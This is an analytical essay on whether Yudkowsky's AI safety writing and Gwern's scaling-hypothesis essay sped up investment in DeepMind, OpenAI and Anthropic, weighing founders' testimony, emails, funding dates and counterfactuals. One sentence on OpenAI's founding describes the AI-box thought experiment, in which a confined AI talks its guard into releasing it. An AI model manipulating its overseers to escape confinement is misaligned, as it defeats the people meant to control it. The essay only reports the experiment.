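# Did AI safety discourse and scaling-hypothesis writing accelerate AGI investment?

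## The claim and how it could be tested

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Yudkowsky had spent more than two decades arguing that such a system would probably kill everyone. Altman's remark is one version of a wider claim that people who warned about advanced AI, and people who argued early that larger neural networks would keep improving, drew money and talent into building it.

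Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2009 the community blog LessWrong, according to a profile in TIME (2023). Much of the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, writers and funders whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, grew up around the institute and the blog. He did not at first oppose building AGI. In a New York Times profile that ran in India as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel remembers him as a teenager who expected AGI soon and seemed to think that nobody else was smart enough to create it.

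People who debate the claim often cite DeepMind and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to make AI safer. It later adopted a for-profit model, raised billions of dollars and released ChatGPT.

The other writer is Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist usually called Gwern, who wrote about the scaling hypothesis, the claim that neural networks keep gaining general abilities as their size, data and computing power grow. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts using examples. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an August 2024 conversation, Branwen presents the hypothesis as the triumph of computing power over elegance.

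A scaling law is narrower than the scaling hypothesis. It is a measured formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. Typically the error falls by about the same fraction each time computing power rises tenfold. An investor can use the formula to estimate how much lower the error should be for a model that costs ten times as much. But the investor can't tell from the formula alone whether the lower error will bring the ability to write software or do research. Expecting those abilities also requires believing the scaling hypothesis.

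### What Altman wrote, and how people took it

Altman backed the general remark with three specific claims. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The full post appears in Smoking Robot's newsletter item *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), and its wording matches quotations in the established press. The New York Times quoted the phrase about OpenAI, and Bloomberg quoted the opening line in a March 2023 newsletter, which Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reproduces.

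Altman marked the superlative as his opinion and introduced three specific claims with "certainly", but he knew about some of them more directly than others. He can report his own interest in AGI, and he took part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind found its first backers years before OpenAI existed, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him about its funding. Yudkowsky's influence on him also seems to have come through writing and mutual acquaintances, since Yudkowsky told him publicly in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, they had never met.

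After the post, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this. Bloomberg's writer thought Altman seemed to be rubbing salt in a wound, and on one reading simply trolling. Yudkowsky has described crying alone late at night after OpenAI's creation, which he took as humanity's choice not to rise above itself. Smoking Robot also saw the post as Altman hitting back at Yudkowsky for predicting doom on a podcast, but the post came before the podcast.

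Altman could also have meant it sincerely. His essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published the same month, sorts possible futures by how soon AGI arrives and how fast it then gives way to much more powerful successors, a process called takeoff. Altman writes that he and many colleagues think short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination. Someone who holds that view can sincerely thank a person for bringing AGI forward. Altman had also sought criticism of the essay from Yudkowsky's side, and Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute went through a draft point by point in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. Later in February, Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, which is consistent with either reading.

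Yudkowsky told Bloomberg he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment. Later writers have mostly ignored this ambiguity. *The end is nigh*, Alton's piece for The Spectator, cites the line about OpenAI as straightforward proof of Yudkowsky's influence, much as the New York Times does. These articles add no independent evidence, because they all rely on the same post. The post could be accurate even if Altman meant it as a taunt, so its three specific claims need checking either way.

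### How talk could bring in money and people

The most diffuse route to investment is a change in what people believed about AGI. Around 2010, a scientist who named AGI as a goal risked looking like a crank. Writers who treated it as a real prospect, even a terrible one, made the goal easier to admit to, because people who warn about a technology assume it can work. Altman's first specific claim is about this route. Its effect is also the hardest to measure, because AI's successes were changing the same people's minds.

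Introductions are much easier to trace because they involve named people, dates and investments. The standard example is Yudkowsky introducing DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel.

Another route is fear of a rival. Someone who expects AGI and distrusts the leading laboratory has a reason to start a new one, which the next founder may distrust in turn. DeepMind's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about safety and about being safer than DeepMind, which he called "a competitive safety thing". If this route matters, the warnings set off a series of new laboratories as well as helping one company raise funds.

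Investors can also respond to a quantitative case for spending that doesn't rely on fear. A scaling law describes how model performance improves with scale, and an essay like Gwern's gives investors a reason to think further improvement will be valuable. Evidence that scaling arguments increased investment would therefore barely strengthen or weaken the charge against Yudkowsky.

Safety writing also led some people to work at AI companies. Yudkowsky wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction to teach his ideas about reasoning, and the DT Next reporter routinely meets employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that it inspired their choice of career. Some readers went to work for Yudkowsky's institute, others for OpenAI and Google. A researcher who joins a company to make its models safe may also make them more useful, and so easier to sell. When safety work or safety writing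 unintentionally helps make AI more powerful, the effect is usually called a capabilities externality.

### From "this followed" to "this made the difference"

Even if every story of influence is true, and the founders read the warnings, met the funders and started the laboratories, AGI may be no closer than it would otherwise have been. The counterfactual effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The size of that effect depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing.

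Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field needs 100 units of progress to reach AGI and makes 10 a year when a certain laboratory is running, 4 from that laboratory and 6 from everyone else. If an introduction to a funder lets the laboratory start in year 0, the field reaches AGI in year 10. Without the introduction, the laboratory finds another backer and starts two years later. In the meantime, rivals hire some of the people and raise some of the money it would have had, and they make up half of its missing work. The field then makes 8 units a year for two years, has 16 units instead of 20 at the end of them, and reaches AGI in year 10.4. The introduction therefore starts the laboratory two years earlier but brings AGI forward by only a little under five months.

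In general the shift is d × s × (1 − r), where d is the laboratory's head start in years, s its share of the field's progress, and r the fraction of its work that others would have done in its absence. With d at 2 years and s at 0.4, the answer depends heavily on r:

| What rivals would have done without the early start | r | Shift in the field's arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| All of the missing work | 1 | none |
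| Half of it | 0.5 | about 5 months |
| None of it | 0 | about 10 months |
| Less than they in fact did, for want of a competitor | −0.25 | 12 months |

Much of the disagreement is about the last row. If the other laboratories were substitutes for the first, its early start mostly moved work from one laboratory to another. If they were imitators, who sped up because somebody had shown them a product or a threat, they would have moved more slowly without the first laboratory, so its effect exceeds its own share.

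How easy someone is to replace also changes over time. Very few people in 2010 could have introduced a would-be AGI company to a billionaire willing to fund it. This is the best argument for Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, since an engineer may contribute far more to the technology and still be easier to replace. However, an early push also gives the rest of the world many years to catch up.

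### Sooner money, sooner AGI, more danger

"Accelerate AGI" can mean that investment came earlier or that AGI itself comes earlier. Yudkowsky's critics, and sometimes his friends, also use it to mean that the world is in more danger. One of these can be true without the others.

One reason is overhang, the unused room for fast progress that builds up when hardware or knowledge improves but spending on AI lags. Two years in, the invented field is 4 units behind, but chips have become cheaper and ideas have accumulated in the meantime, so it can now progress at 11 units a year until it catches up in year 6. AGI arrives in year 10 with or without the introduction, so the early investment did not change the arrival date. How far actual AI resembles this depends on what limits progress. If the main limit is the price of computing power, early spending brings the intermediate systems forward but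 leaves the arrival date roughly unchanged. If the limit is a shortage of ideas and of people willing to try expensive ones, each early success brings the arrival date closer.

Whether faster progress meant more danger is equally unsettled. Altman argues in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that shorter timelines make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, partly because less overhang has built up. On this view, early investment made AGI safer. The argument is weaker if early spending also pays for more chip factories, since the world would then reach AGI with more hardware than it otherwise would have had. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and by the spring of 2023 he was calling for a total halt. On his view, every year by which AGI arrives sooner does harm. The danger also depends on who leads the field. Some in the AI safety community think DeepMind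 and OpenAI, despite their faults, are better leaders than the companies that would otherwise have led, which is compatible with the two having sped everything up.

### What testimony, dates and argument can establish

Only founders and funders can say what they read, whom they met and what they remember being moved by. For an introduction or a job, their account may be nearly enough to show that the influence was real. They are much less reliable about what would have happened otherwise. When Altman calls Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI, he is making a claim about what would have happened without him. Altman knows his own reasons, but he knows less about his co-founders' and can hardly know whether somebody else would have opened a similar laboratory in 2016 or 2017. He also had reasons to say it, since the remark gives OpenAI a pedigree in safety and needles a critic.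 Testimony is also selective, because reporters ask about Yudkowsky for the irony, while an investor who put money into AI after seeing a sales forecast has no reason to post about it.

If an investor committed money before an essay appeared, the essay cannot have caused the investment, although earlier drafts, conversations or results that the essay later made famous might have. An investment made after the essay is much weaker evidence about cause, because the writer and the investor may both have been reacting to the same new model. Public dates are also off by months, because companies announce deals long after deciding on them, and an idea can circulate in a small group well before anyone writes it up.

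Estimating the size of the effect requires a counterfactual argument about replaceability, which nobody can observe directly. The indirect signs are how many other groups were already trying, whether several people reached the same idea independently, and how quickly competitors followed one laboratory's success. The speed of followers is easy to misread, because a rival that matches a breakthrough within six months had the staff and computers but might not have tried without seeing someone else succeed. If it needed the example, that supports a large effect.

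## Founders' and funders' accounts of how DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

### DeepMind

Two accounts support Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million), making Thiel DeepMind's first major investor. According to *Book Review*, a post on the Substack Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, Shane Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle and took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

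Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch. He said Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, opened with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day. Hassabis told the Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and chose to open with chess because he knew Thiel loved it. Someone that determined would probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, but the conference would have been harder to replace, because Yudkowsky's institute ran it and Thiel was one of the institute's main donors.

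Thiel may have been even harder to replace. Mallaby said that Hassabis had "no plan B", and that nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Thiel got half the company for about $2 million. As a biographer, Mallaby has some incentive to portray a narrow escape, but Hassabis had already found British investors unhelpful. When he tried to raise money for a games company in the 1990s, a London financier took him to lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

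By late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest further in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review* on LessWrong, whose author finds the second reason bizarre. Large companies had by then started paying for neural networks because the networks worked. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students published a network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton then auctioned the team. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid, though DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because the three wanted to work for Google. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis, who had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, now decided that he had to sell.

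An argument about the danger of AI won Hassabis an investor, Elon Musk, who helped bring in Google as DeepMind's buyer. Thiel's early investment also helped lead to the sale, because Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. They later had lunch at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there, and Musk soon invested. Both reviewers of Mallaby's book say that Musk then bragged about the stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page wanted DeepMind after he saw its system play Atari games, and Google paid $650 million for it, about 290 times what Thiel's firm had put in at the start.

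Google was already outbidding everyone for Hinton's team, though, and would probably have bought more neural-network researchers even without Musk's boasting. The founders' worries had a clearer effect on the terms of the sale. DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused those conditions.

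### OpenAI's founding, in documents and in memory

Altman wrote publicly about the danger of AI before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called for regulation that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of Yudkowsky's institute.

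Neither post names Yudkowsky, but Altman mentions "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", and Yudkowsky ran the best-known of these, playing a confined AI that tries to talk a human guard into releasing it. Bostrom's book also draws on Yudkowsky's work. So by early 2015 Altman was reading and consulting people close to Yudkowsky. But AI's results were changing his mind along with the warnings. He wrote in a footnote that neural networks had captioned photographs better than he expected, and that other learning programs had surprised him at video games.

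In a message to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman went from warning about AI to proposing to build it. He thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and make safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

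These emails are better evidence than anything the two men have said since, because they date from when the decision was being made. But Altman was also using them to persuade Musk to help. Musk was very rich and had publicly compared AI development to summoning a demon the year before, a remark that Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes. Altman therefore had every reason to stress the danger and the rival.

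Musk gives a different account of how OpenAI began. He testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk wanted OpenAI to be the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit.

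The Times places this quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had written "Agree on all". If that date is right, the insult can't have started the project, though it may have made Musk more willing to fund it. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013, which would make Musk's version possible. Musk also tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2014, and Mallaby describes OpenAI as Musk's new plan after that rejection.

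Musk's testimony that OpenAI was founded to save humanity from Google also helped his case, since he was seeking more than $150 billion on the theory that Altman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had lost a power struggle and now ran a competitor. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whose history is correct.

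Musk's private messages from 2015 suggest that his fear was real. In a November email, one of the trial exhibits Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he told Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". Musk first suggested the name "Freemind", to mark the laboratory as the opposite of DeepMind. He also raised the announced funding from $100 million to $1 billion, because the smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others didn't. He gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026).

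### Was Yudkowsky critical to the decision?

Yudkowsky argued that nobody would be able to control such a system, whoever built it. OpenAI's founders worried at least as much that one person or company would control it. Altman testified in 2026 that they started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). That might be hindsight, since Musk's wish for control was an issue at the trial. But Altman's colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written much the same thing in September 2017, when they told Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern that Hassabis might create one.

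OpenAI's founders accepted the safety writers' premise that AGI was possible and dangerous, but their remedy was close to the reverse of what people around Yudkowsky wanted. In an interview at the launch, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman said he expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence and to be open source. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers, quotes that interview and criticises the plan. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

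No released email between Altman and Musk from 2015 mentions Yudkowsky. That counts only a little against Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, because people rarely explain in business emails where they got their beliefs. Altman may also remember reading or conversations that left no record. The documents support a weaker claim, that Yudkowsky helped develop arguments that reached Altman through Bostrom and others. Nothing in them suggests that Altman would have decided differently without him, and they show two other strong motives, fear of Google and surprise at how well neural networks were working.

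Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. He believes a spirit of cooperation had been emerging in the field before then, and he blames Musk for destroying it. Mallaby's book offers some support. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, and Musk attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board in August 2015, then helped found a competitor within months. But cooperation was limited even before OpenAI, since Google, Microsoft and Baidu had bid against one another for Hinton three years earlier.

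Yudkowsky and Altman agree that founding OpenAI mattered greatly, but disagree about whether it was good and who deserves the credit or blame. Yudkowsky's account is as convenient for him as Altman's is for OpenAI, because it places the responsibility on Musk. If the launch did as much harm as Yudkowsky thinks, even a small part in inspiring it would weigh heavily against the good his warnings have done.

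### Donors, then corporations

The safety community also gave OpenAI money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which offered a chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety, rather than from the extra funding. In September 2017 Musk's aide Shivon Zilis wrote that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was annoyed by talk of a for-profit company and might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million. This account is third-hand, and Zilis added that Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

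By then OpenAI's leaders needed money mainly for computing power. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors worried about extinction could not easily pay for computing on that scale. In March 2018 Zilis reported that four or five large corporations were interested in investing, apparently "just for access reasons". Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year.

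Microsoft's deal with OpenAI helped to produce Anthropic. Amodei was leading OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020, and thought Microsoft's money was making the company too commercial. Five people told the Times that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left after this failed. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under much tighter controls. The attempt to remove Altman suggests that the disagreement was real, although a dispute over principle is also a flattering reason to give for starting a competitor.

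Anthropic's first backers had much closer ties to the safety community than DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in May 2021. He had donated to Yudkowsky's institute and has said that Yudkowsky's essays got him interested in the danger of AI. This round is therefore the clearest link between Yudkowsky's writing and a laboratory's early money. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in April 2022. He was then a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and spends a good deal of it on AI safety.

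| Laboratory | Early backers with safety concerns or ties to the safety community | Later corporate money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Thiel's firm, 2010: about $2.25 million | Google's purchase, 2014: $650 million |
| OpenAI | Musk, 2015–2017: about $38 million; Open Philanthropy, 2017: $30 million | Microsoft, 2019: $1 billion |
| Anthropic | Tallinn's round, 2021: $124 million; Bankman-Fried's round, 2022: $580 million | Amazon, 2023: $4 billion; Google, 2023: $2 billion |

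The early sums were small compared with later ones, but they came when the laboratories had no product to sell. This timing matters most for DeepMind, which apparently had nobody else to ask. OpenAI had Musk's promise to cover any shortfall, so other donors were less essential at the start. Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3 and could probably have raised ordinary venture capital, though perhaps with more pressure to sell something quickly.

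Anthropic may also have unintentionally sped up OpenAI. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

### Talent

OpenAI's founders thought recruiting mattered more than anything else, and they used their mission to recruit. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and he admitted in his draft that the pay was low compared to what others would offer. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. He wanted to raise salaries but thought the staff were "all motivated by the mission", and he reported them joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

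A February 2016 message from Brockman, also in *OpenAI Email Archives*, gives some idea of how much the mission was worth to founding staff. They earned $275,000 a year plus a small amount of stock in Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman ran. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Another had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind, so not everyone gave up higher pay to join. Two years later Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". However, the mission that attracted these people combined safety with openness and with not being Google, and the emails don't show how much each part mattered to them.

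Some of the safety community's influence on careers was deliberate. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice charity, has recommended safety work at leading AI companies and listed their vacancies on its job board. Some employees also say that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story inspired their career choice. But many of the people influenced had the skills to work in AI anyway, and nobody has a good count of how many would have done something else without this influence.

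Amodei's career shows how hard it is to separate the two. He had ties to effective altruism, read Altman's warnings in draft and later led the work on GPT-3, which makes him perhaps the most important example of a safety-minded researcher making AI more capable. But he had already worked on neural networks at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, so the warnings can at most have changed where he worked and what he worked on.

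## Gwern's scaling essay and the timing of investment

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. Researchers on Twitter dismissed it as evidence that scaling worked badly, since GPT-3 did not set records on many standard tests. "That made me so angry I had to write all this up," Branwen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. The result was *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which Branwen was still extending in October of that year.

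### The argument

GPT-3 is a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Branwen cared most that it could pick up a new task from a few examples that a user typed in. It could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogy questions from a college entrance exam without being trained specifically for any of these. The gains from size continued at the same rate up to 175 billion parameters, although he had expected them to be fading by about 100 billion.

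Branwen explains why predicting text should produce something like intelligence by following a model through its training and tracking its error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned that "e" is more common than "z" gets down to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits its sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. The error for people is about 0.7 bits.

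The remaining mistakes are rare, so each adds very little to the average error. Guessing between "he" and "she" after a woman's name adds less than 0.02 bits per character, and calling a character alive and then dead ten sentences later adds far less. But to eliminate these mistakes, a model must handle cause and effect, keep track of facts and work out what characters intend. Branwen therefore thinks that removing the last fraction of a bit requires most of what we call intelligence, and that small improvements in prediction can bring large gains in ability.

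A model can also reduce its error by memorising, and Branwen thinks small models trained on little data mostly do that. But the internet contains too many sums for even a large model to store them all. With enough data and training, the simplest way to predict the answers is to learn arithmetic.

Branwen admits that this argument had never convinced him, because training might have needed more text than exists or models far too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind because the gains had appeared in practice, at a price a company could afford. He still could not say which abilities would appear at which level of error, and knew of nobody who could.

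Scaling up language models was cheap by the standards of big science. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and thought $10 million to $100 million would be enough to train models with trillions of parameters. Even a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3 would cost at most about 1% as much as the Manhattan Project.

Branwen blamed the lack of competition on what the other laboratories believed. He thought Google Brain, Google's in-house AI laboratory, was too focused on products. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by first finding the right algorithm for each part of a brain and then scaling up, and it had no need to gamble because Google funded it. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at that approach, so it lost little by betting on scale. Its rivals had the money, hardware and staff to copy it but lacked "the courage of their convictions". If he was right, a determined funder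 could have caught up with OpenAI for less than these companies were already spending on other projects.

### What OpenAI had already published

Most of the essay's evidence came from OpenAI. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as it grows. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data and the best model size for the budget, loss L depends on computing power C as

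L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

| Computing power multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 50% |

An investor who spends ten times as much gets only an 11% improvement in a metric customers never see, so the case for spending depends heavily on Branwen's argument about the last fraction of a bit.

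Kaplan and colleagues also recommended putting most additional computing power into larger models. With ten times the computing power, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger but need only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3. However, Amodei both guided the scaling research and led the GPT-3 project, so OpenAI didn't need to wait for the paper, let alone for Branwen's essay.

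Branwen extrapolated the scaling trend further than Kaplan and colleagues expected it to hold. They warned that the improvement must flatten out eventually, and they expected their formulas to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 had used 3,640, so their estimate, taken literally, put the breakdown less than a threefold increase away. Branwen extended OpenAI's updated curve to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute and got a further drop in loss from 1.73 to 1.24, though he presented this as a hypothetical.

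He also overstated how much GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2. He wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed two units. The GPT-2 figure is in bits, while OpenAI's formula gives its result in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. His projection beyond GPT-3 uses nats throughout, so the mistake does not affect it.

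The idea was also older than the essay. Branwen told Patel that he got it from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who had forecast AGI by 2030 on his blog. He thinks a 2017 Baidu paper on scaling laws should have been the most important paper of that year. Branwen's contribution was to bring this material together, explain why lower loss should matter and argue that disbelief held back OpenAI's rivals. Several of the people best placed to act on the idea already believed it, including Legg at DeepMind and Sutskever and Amodei at OpenAI.

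### Did the writing move anyone?

Patel introduced Branwen as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but he named none of them and gave no example. Branwen wrote more modestly that he did the interview to get "my small part of the story" on the record. In 2020 he asked in the essay whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes". He attributed the race to GPT-3 in that note and did not claim that the essay contributed.

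This is very thin evidence for a large effect on investment. The essay may have persuaded engineers to join a lab pursuing scaling, or investors to take one seriously, without any of them saying so publicly. But Patel's remark about Branwen, unlike Altman's claims about Yudkowsky, contains nothing specific enough to check against other people's accounts.

Some people in the safety community thought that spreading the scaling hypothesis was dangerous. In the LessWrong post *Just pivot to AI the secret is out*, the writer says they used to believe that any cool AI project risked convincing more people of the hypothesis, but dropped this objection after concluding that the secret was out. The post shows that people feared the idea's spread, but it doesn't identify anyone who invested because of it.

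The LessWrong debates of summer 2020 are more useful because the participants made predictions. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, argued that companies could already build far more powerful systems but had not realised it. He expected that within months GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger.

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. By his rough figures, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a $1 billion project would take 1% of that. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. Jones saw hardware supply as a possible obstacle, because GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly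 data-centre sales. A project 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's supply.

A commenter asked why Google had not built something like GPT-3, since it had invented the type of network GPT-3 used. Branwen answered with the diagnosis of Google Brain and DeepMind that also appears in his essay. Another reader worried that this answer was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with [OpenAI]". A third replied that technology executives hardly needed an essay to make them ask why a competitor had something they lacked.

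Others on LessWrong thought the large companies would scale up anyway, one paper at a time, because bigger models worked better. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion, though neither company was betting on scale as a route to AGI. On this view, OpenAI was ahead by a few years at most. Branwen replied that a few years could decide who got to AGI first.

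The technology news site Slashdot carried Jones's argument, so it reached well beyond the safety community. But nine months later no company had publicly attempted anything close to 100 times GPT-3's computing power. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones called his post "shrill" and wrote that convincing people with large budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to change career, and his own move was towards AI safety.

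This is good evidence against a large, quick effect. For most of a year the argument for scaling was public, GPT-3 supported it and the money was available, yet spending on the scale Jones expected did not appear. However, companies can change direction long before they announce anything. By 2022 Branwen thought that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved "enormously towards scaling", and that DeepMind had started fairly soon after GPT-3. But executives at both could read OpenAI's paper, so their change of direction is weak evidence that the essay mattered.

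### Investment before and after ChatGPT

Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI, in 2019, came before both Kaplan and colleagues' paper and Branwen's essay, so neither publication can have caused it. OpenAI had already created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, and Branwen cites this in the essay as evidence that the company was betting on scale. Anthropic raised its first funding round in 2021, after the essay, but its founders' work on GPT-3 and Tallinn's earlier worries about AI are enough to explain the investment.

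In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), two years after GPT-3, Branwen called scaling "still a minority paradigm" that most researchers ignored or disliked. He also thought venture capital was "shutting down for a while" and congratulated Anthropic on raising money in time. Large companies were already spending more. Several had built their own versions of GPT-3, and Branwen expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary expense. But he predicted that fear of bad publicity would stop these companies from giving the public direct access to their models.

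OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Branwen later called his forecast about public access his "most important wrong prediction" and described the launch as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and focus on a rival model, Gemini. According to Branwen, this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model that could play games, chat and control robots.

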